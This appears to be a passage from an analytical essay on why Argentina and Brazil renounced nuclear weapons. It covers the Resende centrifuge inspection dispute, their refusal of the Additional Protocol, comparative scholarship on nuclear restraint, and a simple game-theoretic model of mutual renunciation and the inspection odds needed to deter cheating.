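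### Screens around the centrifuges at Resende

The best-known dispute over inspection in either country concerned a publicly known plant at Resende, Brazil. In the early 2000s a Brazilian state company was preparing to enrich uranium there for power stations, using centrifuges developed by the navy. When the IAEA wanted to see the machines, Brazilian officials kept them behind panels. The dispute became public in the spring of 2004.

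Brazil's government said the navy's design was original and commercially valuable, and that an experienced visitor might learn how it worked just by looking. Some American critics suspected Brazil of hiding the design's origin. They also worried about the precedent, because the IAEA was then trying to get fuller access in Iran.

IAEA inspectors visited in October 2004, and Brazil and the agency reached an agreement by late November. Brazil kept the centrifuges behind smaller screens but let inspectors see the pipes, valves and connections around them. This gave the IAEA most of what it needed to account for the uranium, because inspectors who can follow every pipe can measure what goes in and out and check for a hidden connection. They learn less about how much each centrifuge could enrich, which they would want to know when estimating how fast Brazil could produce bomb material if it expelled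 them.

The pressure came from the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna and from critics in the United States, although Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, said during a visit to Brazil that October that he was not worried about a Brazilian weapon. The panels hid the machines from Argentina's inspectors too, but Argentina is not known to have demanded a look behind them. It would have had good reason to do so if it had feared a Brazilian bomb.

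### Why neither state accepts the Additional Protocol

After the failure in Iraq, IAEA members approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, an optional agreement that gives the agency more information and wider access. A state that accepts it reports on its uranium mines, its centrifuge manufacturing and its fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit places with no declared material, usually at a day's notice. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but Argentina and Brazil have not.

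In a dissertation on the period from 1995 to 2008, Costa finds that Argentina and Brazil both rejected the Additional Protocol even as their priorities diverged. Brazil was by then pursuing technological autonomy and international status, while Argentina wanted access to foreign markets. Brazil's objection is partly about fairness. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) describes slow disarmament by the nuclear powers as one of the main reasons many South American states hesitate to take on further duties. In its 2008 National Defence Strategy, Brazil ruled out additions to the NPT's obligations until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Giving inspectors the right to ask about centrifuge manufacturing would also reopen the argument over the navy's secrets.

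Both governments also point out that two agencies already inspect their plants. This is a fair answer to doubts about their nuclear accounting, but not to worries about hidden sites, because ABACC and the IAEA check the same list of facilities. The IAEA can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use if the state has an Additional Protocol, but for Argentina and Brazil it can conclude this only about declared material.

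The refusal nearly cut them off from some nuclear imports in 2011. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries that includes both states, was tightening its rules on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and many members wanted to sell only to states with an Additional Protocol. Under the compromise, a buyer without a protocol may qualify, "pending" one, if it applies safeguards with the IAEA that include a regional system of accounting and control. The guidelines do not name ABACC, but the drafters clearly had it in mind. The two states still use this exception fifteen years later, although the word "pending" implies that it is temporary.

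In 2026, the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor was still urging Argentina to conclude a protocol. There is no public sign that Argentina or Brazil had signed one by November.

### A Brazilian submarine and an Argentine icebreaker

Brazil's navy began developing centrifuges in the late 1970s for a nuclear-powered submarine, which it still wants. So far only countries with nuclear weapons operate such vessels. France is helping with the hull, while the navy is developing the reactor. In March 2024, ABACC's secretary and deputy secretary attended the launch of the *Tonelero*, a conventional submarine from the same programme. The following month, the secretary lectured on safeguards and the nuclear-powered vessel.

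In 2022 Brazil formally opened talks with the IAEA on the special arrangement that would exempt submarine fuel from ordinary inspection. No state had ever completed one. The navy does not want outsiders to learn about the reactor's design or the submarine's movements. The IAEA wants to be sure the fuel is in the submarine, because a naval core may hold more than one significant quantity. Inspectors could measure the fuel before loading, seal the reactor and measure again when the fuel comes out, but years might pass between the two measurements. Neither side had announced an agreement by late 2026.

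Argentina has a direct interest in these talks, since its inspectors would lose access to the fuel too. In September 2009 Brazil's vice-president, José Alencar, praised nuclear weapons as a deterrent. According to a cable written late that year by the US embassy in Buenos Aires and later published by WikiLeaks, an Argentine foreign ministry official told the Americans that if Brazil left ABACC to build a weapon, Argentina would probably respond with an advanced but peaceful nuclear project, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker.

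If the official was right, Argentina's restraint did not depend on Brazil's, even in the worst case. Argentina would then have seen the one-sided loss as small, or at least smaller than the harm from breaking the NPT. But this was one official in one conversation, and he had good reason to sound restrained in front of American diplomats. The icebreaker's reactor would also give Argentina a lawful reason to enrich more uranium, so the plan looks a lot like hedging.

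### Argentina moves closer to Washington

Argentina and Brazil have chosen different nuclear partners since Javier Milei became Argentina's president in December 2023. Argentina joined an American programme to promote small modular reactors in September 2025, as its first contributing partner in Latin America, according to Infobae's *Argentina adhirió al programa de Estados Unidos para promover los reactores nucleares* (2025). In February 2026 Argentine and American officials met in Washington and agreed to speed up talks on a new nuclear cooperation agreement, because the current one expires in 2027. They also discussed export controls and safeguards verification, according to Infobae's *Argentina y Estados Unidos ratificaron su cooperación bilateral* (2026). Days later Milei told parliament that he wanted the alliance with the United States to be "state policy", in the words of AFP's *Argentina's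 Milei says wants US 'strategic alliance' to be state policy* (2026).

Russia's ambassador in Buenos Aires said in July that, as far as his side knew, cooperation with Argentina on civil nuclear energy had stopped, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia-Argentina nuclear cooperation grinds to halt as Milei pivots to US* (2026). Brazilian organizations, by contrast, have made agreements with both Russian and Chinese state companies. World Nuclear News' *Brazil's NBEPar and Rosatom create joint venture* covers a deal between a Brazilian firm and Russia's state nuclear company to explore for critical minerals. Forum Macao's *Brazilian university and Chinese company sign memorandum on nuclear research co-operation* (2026) reports that the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro has signed a five-year memorandum with a Chinese state company that includes work on small reactors.

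Relations between Presidents Javier Milei and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva are poor. MercoPress reported in 2026 that Argentine opposition legislators were planning a trip to Brasília to repair relations after Milei's remarks about Lula.

The inspections have continued regardless. In August 2025 the two governments jointly asked the United Nations to consider giving ABACC observer status (UN General Assembly, *Request for the inclusion of a supplementary item in the agenda*, 2025). The committee that oversees the safeguards agreement met in Buenos Aires that October (ENULA, *La ARN coordinó la 23 reunión del Comité de Enlace*, 2025) and again in Rio on 3 November 2026. A week before the Rio meeting, ten new Argentine inspectors were in training. CARI, an Argentine foreign policy institute, cites ABACC as proof that technical cooperation can outlast elections, and events so far support this view.

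American influence could change Argentina's policy on the Additional Protocol. US law requires a country to have full safeguards before it can get a new cooperation agreement, and Argentina has them. The law does not require a protocol, but Washington could still ask for one. Nuclear Engineering International's *Argentina balances nuclear priorities* explains that Argentina's new policy guidelines rank nuclear exports above every other goal, which would make it easier for Argentina to agree. If a protocol helped Argentina sell reactors, solidarity with Brazil would be a weak argument against it. This is speculation for now, because the Argentine government has not announced any such change.

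### Whom the inspections reassure

VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification* implies that Argentina and Brazil exchanged inspectors to show their restraint to other countries rather than to each other. It calls the principle "neighbour-watching neighbour", but it also describes cooperation as a chance for the two states to join the global system "as one front".

The history of the idea also points to the influence of outsiders. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (Bandarra, 2025) traces earlier proposals through archives in Argentina, Brazil and Germany. In 1974 West German diplomats, who wanted to sell reactors to Brazil, suggested a South American inspectorate called SUDATOM, but Brazilian officials were not convinced. Three years later Paul Findley, an American congressman, proposed that Argentina and Brazil renounce nuclear explosives and inspect each other. Brazil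 dismissed his plan as a private initiative. Argentina's foreign ministry liked it, largely because it might ease a dispute with Canada over safeguards and reduce international pressure on Argentina's programme. Even the director of the Atucha plant, who wanted cooperation for technical reasons, told Brazilian visitors in 1974 that it would answer "malicious" accusations about a bomb.

Officials still thought this way in 1991. An Argentine official said he hoped the new treaty would build international confidence in Argentina, which was trying to sell research reactors, and a Brazilian official wanted the United States to lift its restrictions on supercomputers.

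There is some evidence that the neighbours feared each other. Bandarra writes that mistrust persisted among the military rulers of both countries after the dam settlement. He also reports that a small group of Argentine officers around General Leopoldo Galtieri made a loosely organised effort to develop plutonium explosives between 1975 and 1983. If so, Brazilian officers had more reason to worry than the retired officials at the Rio conference remembered. And if only outsiders had mattered, the two governments could have invited the IAEA in without also inspecting each other. But they may have found each other's inspections easier to accept than a treaty both had spent decades calling unequal.

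Elena Maceiras, then ABACC's secretary, said in a speech quoted by ENULA that the agency's results showed the world that both countries had complied, and that its daily work also built trust between them. Her successor, Marco Marzo, traces ABACC to "a process of generating mutual trust" (Marzo, 2025), which would make the inspections a product of trust as much as a source of it.

The conduct of both states since 1994 fits better with the view that the inspections reassure outsiders more than each other. If Argentina had feared a secret Brazilian plant, it should have wanted Brazil to accept the Additional Protocol, even if that meant accepting one itself. Instead it joined Brazil in refusing. The inspections may still give each neighbour a warning. If Brazil sent Argentina's inspectors home, Buenos Aires would know that something had changed, which is useful even to a government that never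 expects such a warning.

If Argentina ever signs a protocol alone, Brazil's reaction will help show why it valued ABACC. Brazil would welcome closer inspection of Argentina if it valued ABACC as a check on a rival, but would object if it valued ABACC mainly as a shared defence against outside demands.

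## Comparative studies of why restraint cost the two states little

Most states have renounced nuclear weapons without striking a bargain with a particular rival. Herzog (2025) argues in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* that they do so even though every state gives something up by renouncing the bomb, because nobody can foresee its security decades ahead. Argentina and Brazil were unusual mainly in holding out for so long. We cannot tell from their history alone whether they gave up little because they acted together or because neither had much use for a bomb. Several scholars have compared the two countries with others, which helps to separate these explanations.

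### Which cases the scholars compared

Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, studied "fence-sitters", states that avoided fully committing to a ban on nuclear weapons, on the Korean peninsula and in South Asia, the Middle East and southern South America. Some of these regions are far more dangerous than others, but governments in both kinds kept their intentions ambiguous for years. Several then changed course while the threats around them stayed much the same. Solingen concludes that threats alone cannot explain the changes, and she looks for the cause in domestic politics.

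Mitchell Reiss's *Bridled Ambition* (1995) covers Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, India, Pakistan, North Korea and the three former Soviet republics that inherited weapons (Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan). In his chapter on Argentina and Brazil, Reiss calls them "rivals, not enemies".

In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Levite asks why the dozens of nuclear-armed states predicted in the 1960s never appeared. He studies nuclear reversal, in which a state starts towards a bomb and then turns back, and he places hedging between pursuing a weapon and giving it up. In *The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation* (2010), Müller and Schmidt ask why states gave up "nuclear weapon activities", a looser category than a weapons programme.

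A study of why some states turned back from nuclear weapons must also look at states that went ahead, because the two groups may share the same traits. Hymans does this in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* by comparing France and India, which built the bomb, with Argentina and Australia, which did not. Mattiacci and Jones use a statistical model of how states move between pursuing weapons, acquiring them and turning back. They find that technical capability makes a state more likely to pursue and acquire weapons. Argentina and Brazil both kept that capability after 1991, so on this evidence their restraint was less secure than that of a country with no enrichment plant.

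In October 1998, people who had taken part in the events offered another view at a workshop on the two countries, held by Los Alamos National Laboratory and the contractor Science Applications International Corporation. *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil* (Doyle 1999) summarises the discussion. Most participants were current or former officials from Argentina, Brazil and the United States, and some were independent researchers. They knew the history well, but many were judging their own work.

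### Debt, inflation and open markets

Economic hardship does not seem to have produced the restraint, because both countries continued their nuclear projects when Latin America's debt crisis hit in the early 1980s. The crisis began in August 1982, when Mexico could no longer pay its creditors, and soon spread to Argentina and Brazil. Argentina still announced in November 1983 that it had enriched uranium, and Brazil's navy kept adding centrifuges. The secret projects were evidently cheap enough to survive the worst years.

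Solingen offers a more specific explanation, dividing each country's politics into two loose coalitions. The first consists of exporters, big banks, finance ministries and skilled professionals. They want foreign loans, investment and technology, which a suspicious nuclear programme puts at risk. They also dislike the programme because it supports the state enterprises and military bureaucracies they are trying to shrink. The second consists of protected industries, public employees and nationalist politicians, who have less to lose from foreign displeasure and can present an independent nuclear programme as a symbol of self-reliance. Solingen expects restraint when the first coalition governs, whether or not the government is elected.

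The timing of the last steps fits Solingen's theory well. Carlos Menem took office in Argentina in July 1989 and Fernando Collor in Brazil in March 1990. Prices rose more than tenfold in both countries during 1990. Both presidents cut spending sharply, sold state companies and courted foreign investors. They signed their common nuclear policy eight months after Collor's inauguration. Solingen also observes that Brazil wavered after Collor resigned in 1992 and his successor, Itamar Franco, began to court nationalists. Brazil's lower house still approved the inspection agreements in late 1993, under heavy pressure from the foreign and economic ministries.

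Her theory explains the earlier steps less well. The military government that signed the 1980 agreement for Argentina had a finance team committed to open markets, which fits the theory, but it had also started the secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. Brazil's President José Sarney stopped paying interest on much of the country's foreign debt in February 1987, but five months later he toured that plant as Argentina's guest. Solingen describes the nuclear cooperation of these years as moderate, with "no real breakthrough". This understates the cooperation, since each government was showing a rival an installation it had recently kept secret.

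Trade between Argentina and Brazil rose from about $1 billion in 1985 to nearly $15 billion in 1998, according to Doyle. Some participants at the 1998 workshop thought this growth had vindicated the decision to end nuclear ambiguity. But the two governments were also cutting tariffs on each other's goods, under the 1986 trade agreement and the common market that followed, and those cuts are a more obvious cause of the growth than inspections.

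### What the programmes cost

Restraint would have cost the two governments little, or even saved them money, if it spared them ruinous spending. Two accounts describe that spending too generally to support an estimate of what either country saved. Solingen writes that "multibillion dollar" nuclear investments of the 1970s were among the main things both states cut in the 1980s and 1990s, but she does not divide the sum by country or year. *Argentina and Brazil*, by Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge, refers to delays and "irrational expenditures" after foreign suppliers withheld technology, but gives no amount.

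Much of that money went into power stations, which the agreements did not restrict. A finance minister who wanted to save money could cancel a reactor without promising anything about bombs. Both countries also dropped plans for reprocessing plants and scaled back enrichment, according to Doyle, but the secret enrichment work was small compared with the power programme. The promise itself therefore probably produced only modest savings.

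Argentina and Brazil would both have struggled to fund a serious nuclear force in the 1980s, when neither government could pay its foreign debts on time. This made the option of building one worth less. Solingen cites an estimate that a weapons programme would have taken three-quarters of all the spending in India's proposed Fourth Five-Year Plan. India tested a device in 1974 anyway, so the estimate presumably covered a full force with the means to deliver it, and the cost for Argentina or Brazil could have been quite different.

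### Denied technology and American pressure

At first the American export law of 1978 seems to have pushed both countries towards secret enrichment. Hymans finds that until the 1990s outside pressure mainly made Argentines keener to acquire the technologies Washington wanted to withhold. Sotomayor (2014) similarly argues that American policy alienated Brazil.

The controls failed partly because other countries were willing to sell. According to Doyle, this changed in the late 1980s, when West Germany, France and Britain began to join the United States and Canada in demanding international safeguards on every nuclear plant in a buyer's country. Earlier in the decade, American diplomats had persuaded some suppliers not to provide key parts for Argentina's reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, which Argentina never completed.

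The two countries accepted international inspectors soon after the suppliers united on export controls. Several workshop participants traced part of the change to a conference in Montevideo in October 1989, organised by the Nuclear Control Institute, an American group. Argentine and Brazilian officials learned there that inspecting each other would not be enough to get the controls lifted. In 1990 Brazil wanted to buy American supercomputers, and Congress objected. Brazil sent two ministers to Washington to give assurances about its nuclear programme, and the sale went through. Both countries signed the Quadripartite Agreement with the IAEA in 1991.

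Pressure from suppliers therefore helps explain why the two states let the IAEA in. It explains much less about why they had begun showing each other their plants in 1987, since doing so brought neither state any relief from the controls.

Scholars and officials disagree about how much credit the United States deserves. Levite gives it most of the credit for the small number of nuclear-armed states, because it created a political climate that discouraged weapons programmes. Most of the workshop participants thought it had only a limited direct influence on Argentina and Brazil. Officials from those two countries had reason to play down foreign pressure, but the Americans present had reason to play it up, so the workshop's verdict deserves some weight. The two views are compatible, because a political climate can make a bomb less attractive everywhere without determining when a particular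 government gives up the idea.

Doyle describes another way the two countries' choices depended on each other. By staying outside the NPT together, they kept other countries from singling out either one for refusing to join. Once one joined, the other would have to defend its refusal alone. Brazil joined three years after Argentina, which is at least consistent with this explanation. If it is right, Argentina's accession made restraint more attractive to Brazil by making refusal more isolating, and Brazil need not have feared an Argentine bomb.

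### Civilian presidents and military programmes

The timing of nuclear cooperation between Argentina and Brazil only partly supports the idea that civilian government caused it. If it did, cooperation should have begun after Argentina returned to civilian rule in December 1983 and Brazil in March 1985, and it should have moved quickly. The November 1985 declaration on nuclear policy and the presidential visits of 1987 and 1988 fit that timing. But generals had signed the first nuclear agreement in 1980, and the two foreign ministries had called for nuclear cooperation in January 1977, during the dispute over the Itaipu dam.

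The change of government in Brazil also had less effect than its date suggests. President-elect Tancredo Neves met Argentina's President Raúl Alfonsín in February 1985, and they promised to work towards mutual inspections. Neves died before taking office, and according to Doyle, his replacement, Sarney, did not support the inspection plan. Brazil's armed forces went on running a secret nuclear programme for years under an elected civilian government. Solingen writes that the navy controlled Argentina's nuclear programme for more than 35 years, until Menem's planning director took charge.

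Civilians therefore took control of the nuclear programmes later than they took the presidency, at about the time of the main agreements. That timing makes civilian control a better candidate explanation than democracy itself, but it is harder to test because Menem and Collor took control of the programmes while they were opening their economies and seeking American goodwill. Solingen adds that elected governments in India and Pakistan failed to agree to give up nuclear weapons, so democracy on both sides is not enough.

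### Rivals without much to fear

Scheinman (2021) disagrees with Solingen and argues that security best explains how states behaved in the few known cases of proliferation. Applied to South America, this means that Argentina and Brazil gave up little because neither needed a bomb to be safe. The Carnegie Endowment likewise finds almost no reason for any country in the region to seek a military nuclear programme today. There was a strong consensus at the workshop that ambiguity had been hindering better relations. Doyle writes that the two countries' security worries about each other were "never overriding". Historians who have used the archives still disagree about how much the neighbours feared each other.

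The low threat between the two states fits the early dates. The dam settlement of October 1979 ended their worst quarrel, and the nuclear agreement followed seven months later. But low threat cannot explain the eleven-year delay between that agreement and full inspection. If the governments had so little to fear in 1980, they could have opened their plants then. Low threat explains well why restraint required little sacrifice, but something else must explain the timing.

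The Falklands War of 1982 brought Argentina and Brazil closer. Brazil represented Argentina's interests in London after Argentina and Britain broke off relations, and Argentine exporters used Brazilian ports to get around a European embargo. Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge call the result a kind of unwritten alliance. But Argentina had lost to a country with nuclear weapons, and a government that judged its needs by the threats it faced might instead have wanted a bomb more, whatever Brazil did.

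Argentina renounced nuclear explosives nine years after the Falklands War, while its dispute with Britain over the islands was still unresolved. Britain, the only nuclear-armed state that Argentina had recently fought, kept its arsenal, so Argentina's restraint could not have been conditional on Britain's. Perhaps Argentina's leaders thought a bomb would be useless in another war over the islands, or expected that trying to build one would do them more harm than good.

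### Leaders who did not want a bomb

Hymans argues that the decision whether to seek the bomb depends on how a leader imagines the nation. He expects leaders to want the bomb if they see their country as locked in hostility with an outside enemy and are proud enough to think it that enemy's equal or better. He calls such a leader an "oppositional nationalist". He describes Argentina's leaders as "sportsmanlike" nationalists, who were proud and competitive but did not see their rivals as mortal enemies. They wanted advanced technology and resented being told they could not have it.

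In an essay for Smith College, Hymans recalls interviewing Dr Varotto, an Argentine physicist who had led the secret enrichment project. Varotto told him that Argentina could have built a bomb but "the bomb was not in our hearts". Hymans doubted him, partly because Varotto acted as if he had something to hide, but came to accept the claim after long research. He looked for important political figures who wanted the bomb and found hardly any, which is stronger evidence than one man's denial. His view is difficult to reconcile with recent archival evidence that a small group of officers tried to develop plutonium explosives, though he could reply that such a group never set national policy.

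Hymans's explanation does not predict what happened in 1990 or 1991, because in his account Argentina's leaders did not want a bomb in the first place. It is also untested for Brazil, which was not among his four cases. If he is right about Argentina, its mutual loss was close to zero, and so was its one-sided loss, unless a Brazilian bomb would have changed its leaders' minds.

### The Koreas, South Asia and South Africa

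Other rivals tried to make nuclear bargains in the same years as Argentina and Brazil, while South Africa gave up its weapons without one.

| Case | Threat from rivals | Economic policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil, 1990–91 | Low | Both opening to foreign trade and investment | Both renounced nuclear explosives and accepted inspection |
| North and South Korea, 1992 | High, with no peace treaty after the war of 1950–53 | South open, North closed | Joint ban, but no mutual inspections |
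| India and Pakistan, 1988–91 | High, after three wars | Both starting to open by 1991 | Promise not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and no renunciation |
| South Africa, 1989–91 | Falling, as Cuban troops left Angola | Under sanctions and trying to end them | Dismantled its six bombs alone |

The two Koreas promised more than Argentina and Brazil did. Their joint declaration took effect in February 1992 and banned enrichment and reprocessing plants as well as weapons. It also provided for mutual inspections, but only at sites that one side chose and the other accepted. A joint commission spent the year arguing about the inspection rules. South Korea wanted to inspect suspicious sites at short notice, while North Korea wanted access to American bases in the South. No inspection took place under the declaration, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

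Conditional restraint was not enough in Korea, where each side had promised to renounce nuclear weapons if the other did. The case does not show which missing condition explains the failure. Scheinman's emphasis on security would point to the military threat. Solingen points to North Korea's closed economy, and argues that reformers there lost out because the economic ties that foreign governments had promised never arrived. North Korea also probably had more to hide than Brazil did, and so had more to lose from inspections.

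South Asia offers a cleaner test. India and Pakistan signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites in late 1988 and have exchanged lists of those sites each January since 1992. In 1991 both had prime ministers who wanted to open the economy, P.V. Rao in India and Nawaz Sharif in Pakistan. Pakistan proposed a regional ban on nuclear weapons, which Rao's government neither accepted nor rejected outright. Two governments with a similar economic outlook, in power at almost the same time as Menem and Collor, thus got no further than exchanging lists of nuclear sites. Solingen argues that India's reformers were politically weak, which is true, as Rao led a minority government. But India and Pakistan had also fought three wars, and India faced a nuclear-armed China.

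Events in 1998 gave Solingen's theory mixed support. She had noted that the Hindu nationalist BJP was hostile to foreign loans and imports and also wanted to build nuclear weapons. The party took power in March, and India tested weapons two months later. Pakistan followed after seventeen days. Its prime minister was again Nawaz Sharif, whom Solingen had described as a champion of free markets. He knew that sanctions would follow and tested anyway. The loss to Pakistan from holding back while its rival went ahead was evidently too large for even an economic reformer to accept.

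South Africa dismantled its weapons in the early 1990s, as CounterPunch's *Going Nuclear, Staying Nuclear* (2015) notes, and joined the NPT in 1991. It gave up more than Argentina or Brazil did, because it had finished bombs. The threat it faced was receding, and its government wanted to end the country's isolation. White leaders may also have preferred not to hand the weapons to a future black majority government. South Africa's case is good evidence that a state can disarm without a rival doing the same. But none of its neighbours was building a bomb, so the case does not show what happens when a state renounces the bomb and its rival builds one.

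South Korea is a better case for that. It began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, then cancelled it and ratified the NPT in 1975, after the United States threatened a major break in economic relations. North Korea accepted no such limit at the time and later built a bomb, but South Korea still has not. American forces on its territory must have reduced the risk, although Solingen thinks that fear for the economy, then growing by more than 10 per cent a year, mattered more than American protection. She also counts Egypt and Taiwan among the states that joined the NPT on their own after "tinkering" with weapons. Both had a rival that had nuclear weapons or was widely believed to have them.

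Reciprocity was therefore not necessary in these cases, and in Korea it was not enough. Low threat fits the outcomes best. The one pair that carried out a mutual renunciation had the least to fear, and South Africa acted as the danger to it receded. South Korea, Taiwan and Egypt show that a state can also renounce under serious threat, at least if it has a powerful state's support or expects severe penalties for refusing. For Argentina and Brazil, acting together probably made restraint easier to defend at home, particularly to officers and diplomats who would have resented conceding anything alone.

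### Few cases and several causes at once

This ranking of causes depends on a handful of countries, and Argentina and Brazil count as one case for most purposes, because each knew what the other was doing and coordinated with it. Within about two years, inflation peaked, reformers came to power in both countries, suppliers jointly tightened their export restrictions and the Cold War ended. With only one pair of countries to study, nobody can test what would have happened without Collor or with a willing West German supplier. Most of the workshop participants doubted that lessons from one case would apply to another, even though they wanted lessons for other countries. They thought that Iran, Iraq and North Korea had much stronger motives for a bomb than Argentina and Brazil did.

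Scholars also disagree about what the two countries wanted from their nuclear programmes. Doyle lists them as states that rolled back a pursuit of nuclear arms, though he finds little evidence that either decided to build any. He notes that in 1967 Brazil's nuclear commission ordered a study of whether a bomb was feasible, and that José Goldemberg, a former science minister, believed the air force would have designed a device. Yet the Argentine and Brazilian participants at the workshop insisted that both programmes had been wholly peaceful. Solingen writes that the two countries nurtured weapons capabilities for over two decades. The Loop's *A plea from South America for diverse perspectives on nuclear politics* treats nuclear technology in the region as a route to development and international status as well as a security matter.

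These labels affect the results. If Argentina had a weapons programme, the case supports theories about why states abandon such programmes, and restraint meant giving up at least the work already done. If Hymans is right that Argentina "never wanted the bomb", it does not belong on a list of reversals, and a statistical model that counts it as one will overstate the effect of whatever else happened around 1990.

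## A model of the price of mutual and one-sided renunciation

Nobody can observe what Argentina would have done if Brazil had refused to renounce nuclear explosives, and there are too few similar cases to infer it from. A simple model can show how much each state would have had to fear the other's bomb for the other's promise to matter, and how good inspections would then have needed to be. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured these quantities for either country, and the units are arbitrary.

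### What each outcome is worth

Suppose two identical states each choose whether to build a nuclear weapon or renounce it. Six quantities determine which choice pays:

- V, the value of the weapon whatever the rival does, for instance as protection against a third country;
- K, the cost of building it;
- S, the penalties that outsiders impose, such as withholding loans and technology;
- W, the extra cost of a race if both states build;
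- A, the extra gain from being the only one of the two with a weapon;
- L, the loss from being the only one without.

If neither builds, each gets 0. The other outcomes follow by addition:

| | Rival renounces | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State renounces** | 0 | −L |
| **State builds** | V + A − K − S | V − K − S − W |

The mutual and one-sided losses can turn out to be negative, so "price" is a more convenient word for them. The mutual price, M, equals the payoff when both build, since renouncing together pays 0:

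**M = V − K − S − W**

The one-sided price comes to M + L, because a state that renounces alone also suffers L. The temptation, T, is what a state would gain by building while its rival keeps the bargain:

**T = V + A − K − S**

The values V = 2, K = 3, S = 2 and W = 1 suit a government that sees little use for a bomb, cannot pay its debts and faces export bans, which was roughly the position of both countries by 1990. The price of mutual renunciation is then 2 − 3 − 2 − 1 = −4, so each state is better off by 4 if neither builds a bomb.

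Neither A nor L appears in the formula for M, so the mutual price is the same for two neighbours who terrify each other as for two who hardly think about each other. This weakens the usual inference from the case. Argentina and Brazil lost little by renouncing together, but they would have lost little whether or not either needed the other's promise. The one-sided price distinguishes these two possibilities.

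### Two readings of the same bargain

Spektor names João Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan as the main advocates of the security-dilemma reading. Setting L at 6 and A at 8 represents this reading, because it makes being the only state without a bomb very bad and being the only one with a bomb very good. The low-fear reading, which the newer archival work favours, needs much smaller values, such as L = 1 and A = 3.

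| | Security-dilemma reading | Low-fear reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual price, M | −4 | −4 |
| One-sided price, M + L | 2 | −3 |
| Temptation, T | 5 | 0 |
| Best response if the rival builds | Build | Renounce |
| Best response if the rival renounces | Build, unless inspectors would probably notice | Renounce, or build and gain nothing |

With the security-dilemma payoffs, a state whose rival builds gets −4 if it also builds and −6 if it renounces. If the rival renounces, the state gets 5 by building and 0 by renouncing too. Each state therefore does better by building whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both renounced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each state would renounce only if the other did, and each would need a way to catch the other cheating as well as a promise.

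With the low-fear payoffs, a state whose rival builds gets −1 if it holds back and −4 if it builds too. It would renounce even if its rival did not, so the rival's promise does not explain its choice.

The price of one-sided renunciation changes sign at L = 4, so the historical dispute is about whether each government thought a neighbour's bomb would hurt it more than a race would. Settling whether L was 1 or 2 is unnecessary, because the sign is the same for both.

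The result for the low-fear reading is more sensitive to A. If A were 5 instead of 3, the temptation would be 2, and each state would like to be the only one with a bomb but would back down if the other built first. Game theorists call this chicken. A joint treaty could then help even neighbours who would not match each other's bombs, because it would stop them from racing to build first.

### How often inspectors must catch a cheat

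Suppose inspectors catch a state that builds in secret with probability p, and both states then build openly. The cheat gets T if it escapes notice and M if it does not. Keeping the bargain pays 0, so a state complies if:

**(1 − p)T + pM ≤ 0**

Rearranged, this means p must be at least T / (T − M). On the security-dilemma numbers, that is 5 / (5 + 4), or 5/9. At a 50 per cent chance of detection, cheating yields 0.5 on average and is worth trying. At 60 per cent, it yields −0.4. On the low-fear numbers, T is 0, so any value of p is enough and the bargain could hold even with poor inspections.

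Penalties from outsiders can lower the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If S rises from 2 to 4, the temptation falls to 3, the mutual price falls to −6, and the required chance of detection drops from 5/9 to 1/3. Raising the cost of a race by the same amount reduces the required chance only to 5/11, because an undetected cheat never has to race. Outside penalties may help explain why Argentina and Brazil could accept such a cheap inspectorate.

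Several complications raise the standard:

- **Late detection.** If a cheat has already gained a head start worth 2 when inspectors notice, being caught costs it only 2 instead of 4, and p must be at least 5/7. With a head start worth more than 4, no inspection would be good enough, because the state would come out ahead even if inspectors were certain to catch it.
- **False alarms.** If there is a 10 per cent chance that inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state, and both then build, honesty itself pays −0.4. The required chance of detection rises to 60 per cent.
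- **A choice of methods.** A cheat would pick whichever route inspectors watch least. If they would catch 90 per cent of diversions from declared plants but only 30 per cent of secret plants, the figure that matters is 30 per cent. On the security-dilemma numbers, a secret plant would then bring an average gain of 2.3.

The last complication makes both governments' refusal of the Additional Protocol even harder to explain on the security-dilemma reading. A defender of that reading could reply that each country's intelligence service and engineers also monitored the other country, which would raise p.

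The formula also counts outside penalties against a state that cheats, even when nobody detects its bomb. One justification is that a secret weapon can't influence other states, so the cheating state would eventually have to reveal it to benefit from being the only one with a bomb. If a state could get the full advantage while keeping its bomb secret and avoiding the penalties, the temptation with the low-fear numbers would be 2, and inspectors would need at least a one-in-three chance of catching the state.

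### Whether the neighbour would retaliate

The calculation so far assumes that a state responds to its rival's cheating by building its own bomb. It would do so with the security-dilemma numbers, where building gives it −4 and holding back gives it −6, but not with the low-fear numbers, where it would give up 4 to avoid a loss of 1. A threat to retaliate is therefore credible only when the one-sided price is positive.

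Fear of the neighbour's bomb thus stops a state from renouncing alone, but it also makes the state's threat to respond believable, which holds the other side to a joint bargain. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) reaches a similarly surprising result by a different argument. In its model, a larger advantage for attackers over defenders can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions, although scholars usually assume that an attacker's advantage makes the world more dangerous.

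The little evidence about how Argentina would have responded fits the low-fear numbers. The Argentine official who talked to American diplomats in 2009 expected his government to answer a Brazilian bomb with something like a nuclear-powered icebreaker. A partial precedent came in the 1980s, before any treaty, when Brazil's armed forces prepared what looked like a nuclear test site at Cachimbo. Brazil never officially told Argentina about the site, but according to Spektor, Argentine officials knew about it and went on improving relations. Shafts are a long way from a bomb, so this does not prove that Argentina would have tolerated one. But a government that believed it was in a prisoner's dilemma should at least have slowed the improvement in relations.

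If the neighbour would not retaliate, only outsiders could punish a country that cheated. Inspections would still be useful, because lenders and suppliers could use a report from ABACC or the IAEA to decide when to act.

### Absolute and relative gains

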